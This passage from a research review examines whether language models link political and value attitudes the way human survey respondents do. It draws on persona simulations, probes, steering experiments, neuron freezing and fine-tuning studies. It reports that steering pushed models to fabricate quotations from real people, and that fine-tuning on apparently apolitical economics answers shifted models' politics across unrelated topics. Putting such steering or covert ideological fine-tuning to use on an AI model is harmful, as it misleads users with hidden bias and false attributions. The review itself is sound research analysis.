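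*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse match using the World Values Survey. The researchers compared ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and calculated how the groups' average answers to different questions correlated. When they prompted Microsoft's small Phi-3 model to answer as each group, its pattern of correlations matched the human one at only 0.158. Versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group did better on individual questions but worse on the pattern, at 0.090. Two random halves of the human data matched at 0.999.

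In the Reddit result, training on text that a group wrote did not reproduce the way opinions vary across groups. This is a different failure from exaggeration, since an exaggerated pattern would still resemble the original. The result may not apply to larger models. Correlations across ten group averages also differ from correlations across individuals, and the groups overlap. But the result is still a reason for caution about the bundle explanation.

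### Stereotypes with some truth in them

Models exaggerate party differences even when nobody asks them to play a person. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales from the American National Election Studies. They compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves, and measured the exaggeration with a number γ:

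predicted Republican average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a γ of 1 means it overshoots the Republican average by the distance between the parties. Survey respondents who guessed the parties' positions had an average γ of 0.44, while the models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

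On a health insurance scale where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance, Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. People guessed that these averages were 5.1 and 2.9. GPT-3.5's answers were 6.9 and 2.3, a gap more than twice as large as the real one.

Jeoung and colleagues connect this to the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging a group by whatever most distinguishes it from another group. For example, few people of Irish descent have red hair, but it is rarer elsewhere, so people think of it as typically Irish. If writers exaggerate in this way when they describe each other, their text will make attitudes seem more tightly bundled than they are, even when the writers' own attitudes are loosely connected, and a model could learn the exaggeration.

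But the question was about parties, and a party's leaders usually hold more extreme positions than its voters. The survey averages also pool several decades, including years when the parties were closer together, while a model's answers probably reflect recent politics. Both differences make the models look less accurate than they are.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) avoids the first problem by having models answer as individuals. In the General Social Survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% in people and as high as 67% in a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were no better than much smaller models. The results for gender roles and banks are extreme cases. When models gave a single answer, the median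 excess over the human figure across questions and groups was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey.

### Whether the text is the cause

Simulated publics show what a model writes about types of people when prompted, but they don't isolate what it learned from text, because the way researchers collect the answers can itself exaggerate how closely opinions follow ideology. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals agree with a statement. If the groups are the same size, ideology explains 4% of the variation in answers. But if the model always gives each group's most likely answer, every simulated conservative agrees and every simulated liberal disagrees, so ideology explains all of the variation.

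Always taking the likeliest answer, or something similar, may explain a result in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025). In 80% of the demographic subgroups that GPT-4 simulated, more than 95% of the answers on abortion were the same. In the real survey, this was true of 40% of subgroups. Taking the likeliest answer cannot fully explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, because Bang and colleagues sampled answers from the models' probabilities instead.

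A persona prompt may also make a model overreact to whatever it mentions. In a real experiment, news stories shifted people's opinions on the stories' own topics by 0.10 standard deviations. When Bang and colleagues showed the same stories to simulated people, the shift was 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. If a short news story has several times its normal effect on simulated people, the words "strong Republican" may also have an exaggerated effect, even if the model has learned the correct correlations.

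Models also give over-consistent answers on topics where politically engaged writers are an unlikely cause. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had 37 models answer questions about work and organisational change as Lithuanian employees. The models' answers were too coherent and varied too little, but changing a person's job role in the prompt moved them by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Models can therefore give over-coherent answers without exaggerating the differences between groups, which suggests that the two problems have partly separate causes.

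Post-training may also exaggerate the bundles. Bang and colleagues tested only post-trained models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that most such research does the same. It cites evidence that post-trained models give similar answers across different prompted identities, while base models come closer to the real spread of opinion.

The appendix to Jeoung and colleagues' paper compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. We averaged the results over its ten questions. The real gap between the parties was 1.07 points, while people guessed 1.52, the base model 1.64 and the chat model 2.14. On these figures, the model exaggerated about as much as people did after pretraining, and more after post-training. But the base model was erratic, placing Republicans to the left of Democrats on urban unrest and six points to their right on health insurance. The comparison also covers only one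 old model and ten questions, so it is not conclusive.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that nobody has studied whether models playing personas rely on associations found in human surveys or on their own. Running the same survey on matched base and post-trained models would help answer this. Researchers could also replace the party label with several paragraphs by a real author and compare the models' predicted answers with the author's actual ones. If the excess correlation remained in the base model without a label, the training text would become a much more likely cause.

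Whatever causes the exaggeration, researchers could test whether it predicts the effects of fine-tuning. They could measure how strongly attitudes correlate among a model's simulated respondents, fine-tune the model on economics, and see whether its views on other subjects shift by the amounts those correlations predict or by the smaller amounts that surveys of people predict.

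## What probes show about value directions inside models

Researchers can test for shared geometry without fine-tuning a model, by measuring how much its directions for different attitudes overlap and how pushing the model along one direction changes its other attitudes. They have found directions for politics and values in many open models, and some of these directions overlap in roughly the way people's values correlate. However, the overlap depends heavily on how researchers build the directions, and few studies compare it with correlations between people's attitudes.

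### One direction for party

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) trained probes on three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. The probes used the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between places in the text, to predict lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores. These scores place members of the US Congress on a left-right scale based on their votes. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, and changing the activations of the relevant heads changed the slant of the models' writing.

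A DW-NOMINATE score combines votes in Congress on taxes, crime, abortion and all other issues, so the issues are already bundled in what a probe for the score predicts. Such a probe can show that a model represents where a politician stands overall, but not whether the model connects one issue with another.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used party labels instead of votes. The dataset contained 190,491 tweets posted by sitting members of Congress between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Each probe was evaluated by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic tweet, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and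 was 0.945 at layer 18.

Training a probe on party labels also builds the attitude bundle into the probe. Suppose a model represents opinions on taxes, guns and abortion along three orthogonal directions, so that a push along one does not move the others. Each direction still separates Republicans from Democrats in tweets from Congress. A probe trained to tell the parties apart across all the tweets will use all three, and if the subjects are equally common and equally clear, it will point along their sum. A push of size 1 along this sum moves the model's opinion on each subject by 1/√3, or about 0.58, so steering would change all three opinions at once even though the model does not connect them.

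A better test would be to train the probe only on tweets about taxes, then check whether it separates the parties' tweets about guns. The gun tweets should also come from members whose tweets were not in the training data, because the probe could otherwise improve its accuracy by recognising individual writers.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the score could also be this low if it occupied one. For example, one number in the activation could be party lean plus a lot of noise from the tweet's topic, and another could be the topic noise alone. The parties would then differ on average only in the first number, so subtracting the averages would give a direction that uses only that number, including its noise. A trained probe could subtract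 the second number from the first and recover party lean almost perfectly. Because the trained probe's direction depends on the noise as well as on party, the angle between two trained probes is a poor measure of how closely a model connects two attitudes.

When Tam asked Llama which party a tweet came from, Llama was right only 64.4% of the time, so it may hardly use some of the information the probe found. Many tweets give no clue to the party, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", but they can't explain the whole gap between the probe and Llama's answers. If a third of the tweets were impossible to place and the rest were easy, the AUC would be about 0.945, and the best possible guesses would still be right 83% of the time.

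Steering gives better evidence than probing that a model uses a value direction. Tam pushed the activations along the probe's direction at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. The model described Medicare for All as more equitable when pushed left and as a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. It also invented quotations from real people, usually people on the side it was pushed toward. Tam gives examples but no success rate, and some of the examples don't fit. The model argued against repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. When pushed left, it called packing the Supreme Court a threat to democracy and attributed that view to Barack Obama.

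Pushing the model left or right sometimes changed its answers to questions that aren't about politics. When asked where in the United States to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. This resembles the links between politics and lifestyle that Assadi described. But the right-leaning answer was a list of the most affordable cities, so the push may have led the model to answer a different question. Its advice about cars showed no such pattern, since it suggested a Tesla and a Toyota Prius when pushed right.

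Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. One feature responded to tweets about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from Republicans. A single feature covering four subjects is roughly what a stored bundle might look like. But those tweets also all attacked the administration, so the feature may instead represent opposition to the government in power.

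### Separate directions for separate subjects

Voters for France's National Front, a party that people usually place on the far right, get left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue that a single left-right line mixes up different things. They learned separate directions for four kinds of political question:

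| Subject | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

One study used GPT-4o to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines, then extracted directions from eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. By the earlier arithmetic, pushing the model 1 unit towards equality would also move it 0.85 towards authority at layer 8 and 0.17 towards liberty at layer 28. The layer 8 result conflicts with the American bundle and resembles the protection-versus-freedom pattern that Malka, Lelkes and Soto found in many other countries. The layer 28 result weakly fits the American bundle.

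The 0.85 overlap may have a less interesting explanation. Layer 8 is early in a 32-layer model, where activations still depend a good deal on wording. The statements may have used similar words about government control, because the lists of ideas that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o for economic equality and civil authority both include "regulation". If the overlap does reflect meaning, it may come from the shared idea of government control and not from any group of people who hold both views.

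The method is another reason for doubt, because it finds the direction along which the differences between paired opposing statements vary most, whatever that variation is about. The direction has no built-in left or right end, so researchers have to use the labels to decide which is which. If they get one direction backwards, 0.85 should be −0.85. In all eight models, this method was worse at classifying statements than the two alternatives Hu and colleagues tried.

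The −0.17 is a more plausible measure of how the model relates the two subjects, because by that layer directions for the same subject were closely related and directions for different subjects mostly were not. Its size is close to the average correlation of 0.12 between answers from different domains in Baldassarri and Gelman's surveys. But it comes from one pair of directions in one model, and nobody knows in advance which of the 32 layers matters most for fine-tuning, so one could probably pick a layer that supports either side.

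Hu and colleagues treat overlap between subjects as a confusion to remove, but the bundle explanation predicts some of it. On political questionnaires unlike the training statements, their separate probes stayed accurate while a general left-right probe got worse, which is evidence that a single left-right dimension is not enough. Their steering examples concern taxes and inheritance, so they don't show whether steering a model towards economic equality would change what it writes about censorship. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, calls for more research on how such dimensions interact.

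Most of this work also relies on American politics. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) shows that models' political positions can be steered in several languages. But Nourji (2026), in a study of the European Parliament, notes that it was still an open question whether models represent other political systems in the same way. The earlier suggestion to compare countries using economic and cultural conservatism would work for value directions too.

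### Neurons that several topics share

Another way to look for a shared store of political opinion is to see which parts of a model change in fine-tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* identified its general and topic-specific neurons this way. The study used left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, trained on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, it picked out the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions.

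About 4.35% of all neurons passed the threshold for every topic, and only 0.65% were specific to particular topics. The total of 5% follows from the chosen threshold, so the overlap is the interesting figure. Nearly nine-tenths of the selected neurons were the same whichever topic the researchers trained on.

The overlap could arise because the score measures the raw difference in activity, so neurons that are very active in general tend to stand out after any training. Most of the political neurons were in the last layers, where they might affect phrasing more than opinion. Comparing two versions of a model that differ in something unrelated to politics, such as formality, would show how many of the "general" neurons are political.

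Two experiments suggest that at least some of them are. In the first, the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version of Llama 3.1 8B into the original model while it answered questions. This moved the original model to the right on all topics, whereas copying the topic-specific neurons mainly changed answers on their own topic. In the second, they froze the general neurons during right-leaning fine-tuning so that training could not change them. The table gives the typical shift on the five untrained topics, averaged over the six possible training topics, on a scale from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right).

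| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Freezing the general neurons cut the shift on other topics by 33% to 40% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the models still learned the new stance on the topic they were trained on. The paper reports the reduction as about 20%, which for three of the models is the drop in points on the stance scale. Freezing random neurons did not reduce the shift. The general neurons therefore account for part of the spread between topics, but at least 60% of it still occurs when they are frozen.

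Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shift spreads mainly through these neurons. Raising the threshold from 5% to 25% freezes many more neurons, including all those frozen before. Yet after training on crime, this increased the shift on other topics from 0.43 to 0.70 in Llama 3.1 8B, and by less in the other three models. The paper suggests that a looser threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely, but this doesn't explain why freezing extra neurons would bring the spread back.

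The study also doesn't compare the model's shifts with correlations between people's attitudes. It combines the five untrained topics into one measure, so a model that moved most on the topics most correlated with the trained one could get the same score as a model that moved equally on all five. To make the comparison, the researchers would need to report the shift for each pair of topics separately and check it against survey correlations.

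### Twenty values on a circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, asked whether a model's value directions form Schwartz's circle. They used a version with 20 finer values, which separates power over people from power over resources, for example. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so the theoretical similarity between values k steps apart is cos(18° × k), or 0.95 for neighbours.

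For each value, they took 200 questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral towards it, and used these to build a direction. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, then compared the 190 similarities between pairs of values with the theoretical ones. Their main score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs are in exactly the predicted order from least to most similar. (The paper's p-values treat the 190 pairs as independent. They come from only 20 directions, so the p-values are too small.)

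They tried seven methods on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Four start from the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a push that makes the model choose the answer expressing the value, regardless of how it works.

| Method | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| *From differences in activations* | | |
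| Difference in sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Simple mean difference (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| *Optimised on behaviour* | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

A rank correlation of 0.51 means the circle is recognisable but has a lot of error. With the mean-difference method, larger models usually scored higher. The score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Google's Gemma 3 family. Size wasn't the only factor, since the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored only 0.38.

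The near-zero scores for optimised directions pose a problem for the bundle explanation. Many different directions can push a model towards a certain answer, and most need not involve its representation of the value. Fine-tuning also optimises behaviour, so if it finds similar shortcuts, it could change a model's answers on one value without moving the model along the stored pattern. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, similarities between activations partly predicted the effects of actual fine-tuning. The results may differ because fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, while an optimised direction is added at a single layer. Nobody has compared the two methods directly on the same values.

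### When steering one value moves another

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered two base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, towards each value and measured how often they then chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Steering towards some values has a strong effect overall, and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted both effects from the 380 results to isolate the effect specific to each pair of values.

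Schwartz's theory predicts that average transfer falls steadily with distance around the circle. In Qwen, the rank correlation between closeness and average transfer was 0.33 to 0.83 for directions from activations and 0.08 to 0.20 for directions optimised on behaviour. In Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for directions from activations and negative for the optimised directions, which tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

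Weaker steering may explain some of the contrast in Llama. The optimised directions there raised the target value itself by only 6 to 7.5 percentage points, while three of the four directions from activations raised it by 17.6 to 19.9. The two groups were much closer in Qwen. Across both models, a method's match with the circle predicted its transfer better than its effect on the target value did, but the correlations differed by only 0.06 on one measure of transfer and 0.18 on another. These differences are small for a comparison of seven methods in two models.

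A bigger concern is the source of the questions. Nearly all of them come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that annotators had tagged with the values each one expressed. These arguments produced about 25,500 examples, so a typical argument supplied examples for two or three values. An argument about beating the competition might be tagged with both achievement and power. It would make the directions for those two values more similar, and in the transfer test an answer expressing both values would count as a success for each.

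To check for this, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis, favoring arguments with only one tag, though these made up only about half of the new set. The best score in the first table fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the score for simple mean differences fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The score for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, which the researchers take as a sign that the changed mix of arguments caused part of the drop. Even so, shared arguments could explain a substantial part of the original match. Paraphrasing every question and answer had a smaller effect, leaving the best method at 0.44.

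Language models also wrote most of the neutral answers. The researchers checked 100 generated examples by hand and judged 89 valid. The others usually failed because the neutral answer expressed the value or barely differed from the human one. This is unlikely to produce a circle by accident, but if the model that wrote the neutral answers links certain values, those answers could leave traces of the links in the directions.

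The arguments have one advantage over party labels. Nobody specified for the models which values belong together, and the annotators tagged arguments rather than people. If the same argument often appeals to both achievement and power, a model could learn to connect them from individual documents, without learning that people who want one also tend to want the other. The bundle explanation proposes a different source, though both are in human text.

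### What the drop after instruction tuning means

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the scores of all seven methods. Because the pattern was stronger before post-training, most of the resemblance to Schwartz's circle seems to come from pretraining, at least in Qwen3.5-9B, as the third link of the chain requires. This is evidence against the view that values move together only because the people who train assistants reward them together. It is weaker evidence that the pattern comes from human text, because a base model's training data may include text that other models wrote.

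The drop could occur even if post-training strengthened the links between values. If post-training pulled all the values towards a single line from good to bad, the circle would fade, but a push on one value would now move almost all the others. Abootorabi and colleagues would have trouble detecting this because they subtract the average direction before comparing angles, and subtract the overall effects of steering before measuring transfer. Both steps are sensible for testing whether the values form a circle, but they remove any tendency for all the values to rise or fall together, which a study of joint value shifts should keep.

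Another of their measures suggests that instruction tuning may have changed the finer details of the circle more than its overall shape. With the best-performing method, closely related values were more similar than opposing ones by 0.395 before instruction tuning and 0.393 after. With simple mean differences, however, this gap shrank from 0.39 to 0.26.

Evidence from simulated publics also makes it hard to say that post-training weakens bundles, because the chat version of Llama 2 70B exaggerated the gap between American parties more than its base version did. Post-training may make a model's account of party differences cruder while disturbing finer relations between values, or the two models may simply differ. The transfer results are for base models. Repeating that test after instruction tuning, without subtracting the overall effects, would show whether steering one value moves the others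 more or less than it does in the base models.

### From theory to people's answers

Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge that people's real answers only approximate Schwartz's circle. A model could match the circle better than any actual public does, for the same reason that simulated respondents are often too consistent. It could also match the circle while getting a particular country wrong. Replacing cos(18° × k) with the correlations between people's ratings in a survey, one country at a time, would be a simple fix. Abootorabi and colleagues also cite a less encouraging earlier study, in which Kang and colleagues (2025) worked out which values influence which in language models and found that the pattern differed from the human one.

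Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared directions with survey answers, though the survey was about words. In it, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly. For each of 32 scales, the researchers built a direction in Llama 3 models from ten pairs of opposites. The angles between these directions closely followed the correlations between the scales in the survey.

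They then tested whether the angles matter for behaviour. They pushed the model's representation of a word along the direction for one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. For example, moving "piano" towards beautiful should also make the model more likely to call a piano soft. The side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between the directions, as expected from shared geometry. Both the side effects and the intended effect were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) had already reported the same proportional pattern for 28 scales, using the vectors that represent words before the first layer.

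These correlations show that words people rate as more beautiful on average also tend to get softer ratings. They are not constraint, because they don't show that a person who differs from others on one scale also differs on another. A bundle concerns these differences between people, which averaging removes. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism, in which overlap produces side effects, but it doesn't show that attitudes overlap because the same people hold them.

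It also gives some support to the rival idea of a general axis from good to bad. If the 32 directions had been at right angles, any three would have accounted for 9% of their variation. The three most important accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, and the most important ran roughly from good to bad. The same was true of people's ratings. Pushing a model to treat something as "better" could therefore shift many of its other values, whether or not people's attitudes correlate.

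### The angles depend on who is speaking

All these methods assume that a model has one set of directions. But in *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that the angles between directions change with the persona. They told eight post-trained models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and under each instruction they measured 33 directions, including one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad.

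In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, the liberal-conservative direction was almost at right angles to the good-bad one. "Liberal" aligned with "good" at 0.39 under the liberal persona, and "conservative" aligned with "good" at 0.47 under the conservative persona. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but was nearly unrelated to them under the conservative one. Under the conservative persona, "hard" also aligned with "good".

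The researchers compared these changes with two small word models, one trained only on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. For each of the 528 pairs of directions, they calculated how much the cosine of the angle between the two directions differed between the liberal and conservative versions. The differences in the language models correlated with those in the word models at 0.64 on average. This is some of the best evidence that a model's geometry reflects associations in partisan text. But some of the match may be trivial, because each side's text naturally praises its own side. The liberal-conservative direction, which appears in 32 of the pairs, changed by far the most. Recalculating the correlation without those pairs would show how well the rest match.

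The new angles also predicted behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one direction, the side effects under the conservative persona correlated at 0.74 with that persona's angles and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Side effects under the liberal persona correlated at 0.59 with its own angles and 0.44 with the conservative persona's.

This makes it harder to separate speaker inference from shared geometry. Right-leaning economics answers might make a model more likely to write as a conservative, and writing as a conservative might change which directions overlap. The effect on other subjects would then depend on both the persona and the overlap. Research on emergent misalignment often treats a persona as a direction of its own, but these results suggest that a persona also changes how other directions overlap.

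If fine-tuning works partly by changing the speaker, angles measured in the original model can only roughly predict the effects. That may be one reason the best forecasts in Liu and colleagues' experiment fell well short of the ceiling. Researchers could measure the angles again after the first few steps of fine-tuning and test whether the new angles predict the final shifts more accurately.

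## Fine-tuning on political and value-laden data

Fine-tuning a model on political data mostly shifts its other views in the direction that correlations between people's attitudes predict. The size of the shifts depends heavily on the measure. The same fine-tuned model's views can look much more tightly bundled than the public's on one test and no more so on another.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) was the first paper to show that a stance can spread between topics. It found that four early models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, leaned left in their open-ended answers. After fine-tuning on political answers about one topic, two models carried the ideology over to unrelated topics. The speaker's side is easy to infer from openly political answers. In July 2026, Graham and colleagues tested whether a model also adopts a side from material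 with no visible politics, which would be more surprising.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 200 technical questions, such as what determines the optimal tax base. It answered each one three times, once from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics, once from that of a left-leaning school, and once as a balanced textbook would. Its instructions forbade any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. GPT-4.1 received only the questions and answers, not those instructions.

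A judge model, also GPT-4.1, scored the political lean of each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a prompt p about subject k is

Δₖ(p) = (mean score of the fine-tuned model) − (mean score of the original model)

where each mean covers several responses to the same prompt. The average shift on subjects outside the training data was −0.186 for the right-leaning set and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. A fuller breakdown over ten subjects puts them at −0.20 and +0.20. Criminal justice moved by −0.32 and +0.20, and cultural taste by −0.13 and +0.20. A control set of neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by only −0.02 and +0.05.

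Three other judge models produced almost the same pattern of shifts. But all the judges used the same instructions, which classify individual responsibility and free markets as right-leaning, and systemic causes and regulation as left-leaning. An answer about crime that focuses on incentives would score as right-leaning even if the model was only applying economic reasoning to a new subject. For example, the right-leaning model attributed remaining racial disparities more to skills and preferences than to discrimination. That is a conservative position, but it is also how some economists explain wage differences.

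Style also had some effect. When Claude rewrote the answers in a chatty assistant's tone but kept the same arguments, the average shifts shrank to −0.13 and +0.16.

Claude wrote the answers, so they might contain its own stereotype of a right-wing economist. Graham and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by American think tanks. The 147 right-leaning answers, on tax and economic policy, moved it by −0.07 on average, including −0.08 on criminal justice. The 92 left-leaning answers moved it by +0.11, though that set was less narrow because it included material on guns and immigration. The effect doesn't require synthetic text, but it was smaller with the think-tank answers.

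### Results without a judge

Graham and colleagues also used tests that don't require a judge. In one, the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original version always listed the right-leaning answer first, and training on the right-leaning set also made the model more likely to pick the first option. Averaging over both orders reduced the shift for that set from −0.38 to −0.27, which is still large.

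OpinionsQA contains 1,506 questions from Pew surveys. Its score here is the similarity of a model's answers to those of Democrats minus their similarity to those of Republicans. The Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, scores people on an economic axis and a social axis. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Measure | Original model | Right-leaning set | Balanced set | Left-leaning set |
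|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, average shift | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Share of left-leaning choices | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| OpinionsQA | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Political Compass, social | −8.10 | −6.62 | −5.74 | −9.49 |
| Gemma-3 12B, judge's score, average shift | – | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

(All rows are for GPT-4.1 except the last, which is for a smaller open model from Google.)

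The changes on OpinionsQA look tiny, partly because the score can't exceed the distance between the two parties' own answers, which is small on many questions. On the 2020 gun questions, the left-leaning model scored 0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03. On trust in science, both stayed at about zero. Because the score can change substantially only on topics that divide the parties, we can't learn much from this test about which topics are most tightly bundled.

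On the Political Compass and in Gemma, the balanced set moved the model further right than the right-leaning set did. It also raised GPT-4.1's score for extreme answers to leading hard-right questions from 0.09 to 0.28, as much as the right-leaning set did. So a good part of the rightward movement did not depend on the answers in the fine-tuning data leaning right.

The drift may have occurred because GPT-4.1's usual answers about economics lean left and imitating balanced ones moves it towards the centre, even if the economics itself has no right-leaning implications. The drift also doesn't seem to require economics. Training on scientifically accurate answers about food safety shifted Gemma's political lean by −0.03, nearly as much as training on right-leaning economics. Gemma's leftward shift of +0.09 is much better evidence that the stance of the training answers matters.

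Graham and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they added one generic assistant example for every economics example. The left-leaning set still moved GPT-4.1 by +0.10, with a clear shift on all ten subjects. The right-leaning set moved it by only −0.02, with clear shifts on just the environment and science. Shared reasons could explain the shift on the environment. A shift on criminal justice would have been better evidence for bundles, but it disappeared with the right-leaning set, while the left-leaning set still produced a shift of +0.14.

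### How the size compares with surveys

On new economics questions, the judge's scores shifted by −0.26 for one model and +0.24 for the other, so the stance effect (half the gap between the two models) is 0.25. On the other ten subjects it is 0.20, or 80% as large.

Based on the American election surveys that Baldassarri and Gelman analysed, the expected figure is at most 52%, no matter how many economics answers the training set contains. A figure of 80% would require people's views in different domains to correlate four-fifths as strongly as their views within a single domain. Simulated publics come closer to that than real ones because they exaggerate correlations between domains more than correlations within them.

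The Political Compass results were different. The stance effect was 3.0 points on the economic axis and 1.4 on the social axis, so the social effect was 48% of the economic one. For the versions in an assistant's tone, the effects were 5.1 and 1.1, or 22%. These ratios are rough because the two axes use different units and the left-leaning model had already reached the end of the economic scale. But they don't suggest that the model's views are more tightly bundled than the public's. The judge may be counting an economic style of argument as a change of opinion, which a questionnaire with fixed answers would not do.

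Right-leaning training moved criminal justice most and cultural taste least, while left-leaning training moved history and health most and personal relationships least. Across the ten subjects, the sizes of the two sets of shifts have a correlation of almost exactly zero. If correlations between attitudes explained the shifts, the same subjects should have moved most in both cases, because a correlation has no direction. For example, if views on crime go with economic views more closely than views on health do, crime should move more than health after either kind of training.

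There are only ten subjects, and the margins of error are wide compared with the differences between subjects, so this isn't strong evidence against bundles. But it is what one would expect if each kind of training moved the model along a single left-right axis and the differences between subjects were mostly noise. If the model had learned in detail which attitudes go together, the results should have shown more sign of it.

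### Five examples in a prompt

In the few-shot comparison, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". Averaged over five random draws, left-leaning examples moved the ten other subjects by about +0.15, and right-leaning examples moved them by only −0.01. Both figures combine the effect of the examples' stance with a shift common to both sets of prompts, so the −0.01 alone doesn't show that right-leaning examples had no effect.

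However, other examples also moved the model left. Answers from a snobbish lover of classical music moved it left by +0.11, even though fine-tuning on the full set of those answers moved it slightly right. The prompt therefore seems to add a leftward push, perhaps because it elicits opinions from a model that already leans left. For economics, this common push is +0.07 and the stance effect is 0.08.

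The prompt's stance effect on new economics questions was 0.19, so its effect elsewhere was 42% as large, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. From the election surveys, we would expect 31% for five answers and 52% for an unlimited number. By this measure, a prompted GPT-4.1 generalises about as far as we would expect from the survey correlations, and a fine-tuned one generalises much further. The agreement between the prompted model and the surveys could be a coincidence, given the doubts about the judge's scale. If it holds up, GPT-4.1's existing associations were roughly as strong as people's, and something besides human correlations must explain the extra spread from fine-tuning. One candidate is repeated training on the same answers.

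When the prompt described the economist instead of showing examples of the answers, GPT-4.1 took on the dry academic tone, but its views on other subjects changed less coherently.

### The word "right"

After right-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 turned right more often. It also preferred starboard to port more often (58%, up from 47%) and clockwise to counterclockwise (63%, up from 59%). The model seems to have connected the economics answers with the idea of the right, and that idea with the right-hand side of a ship. The association isn't just with the word "right", because "starboard" doesn't contain it.

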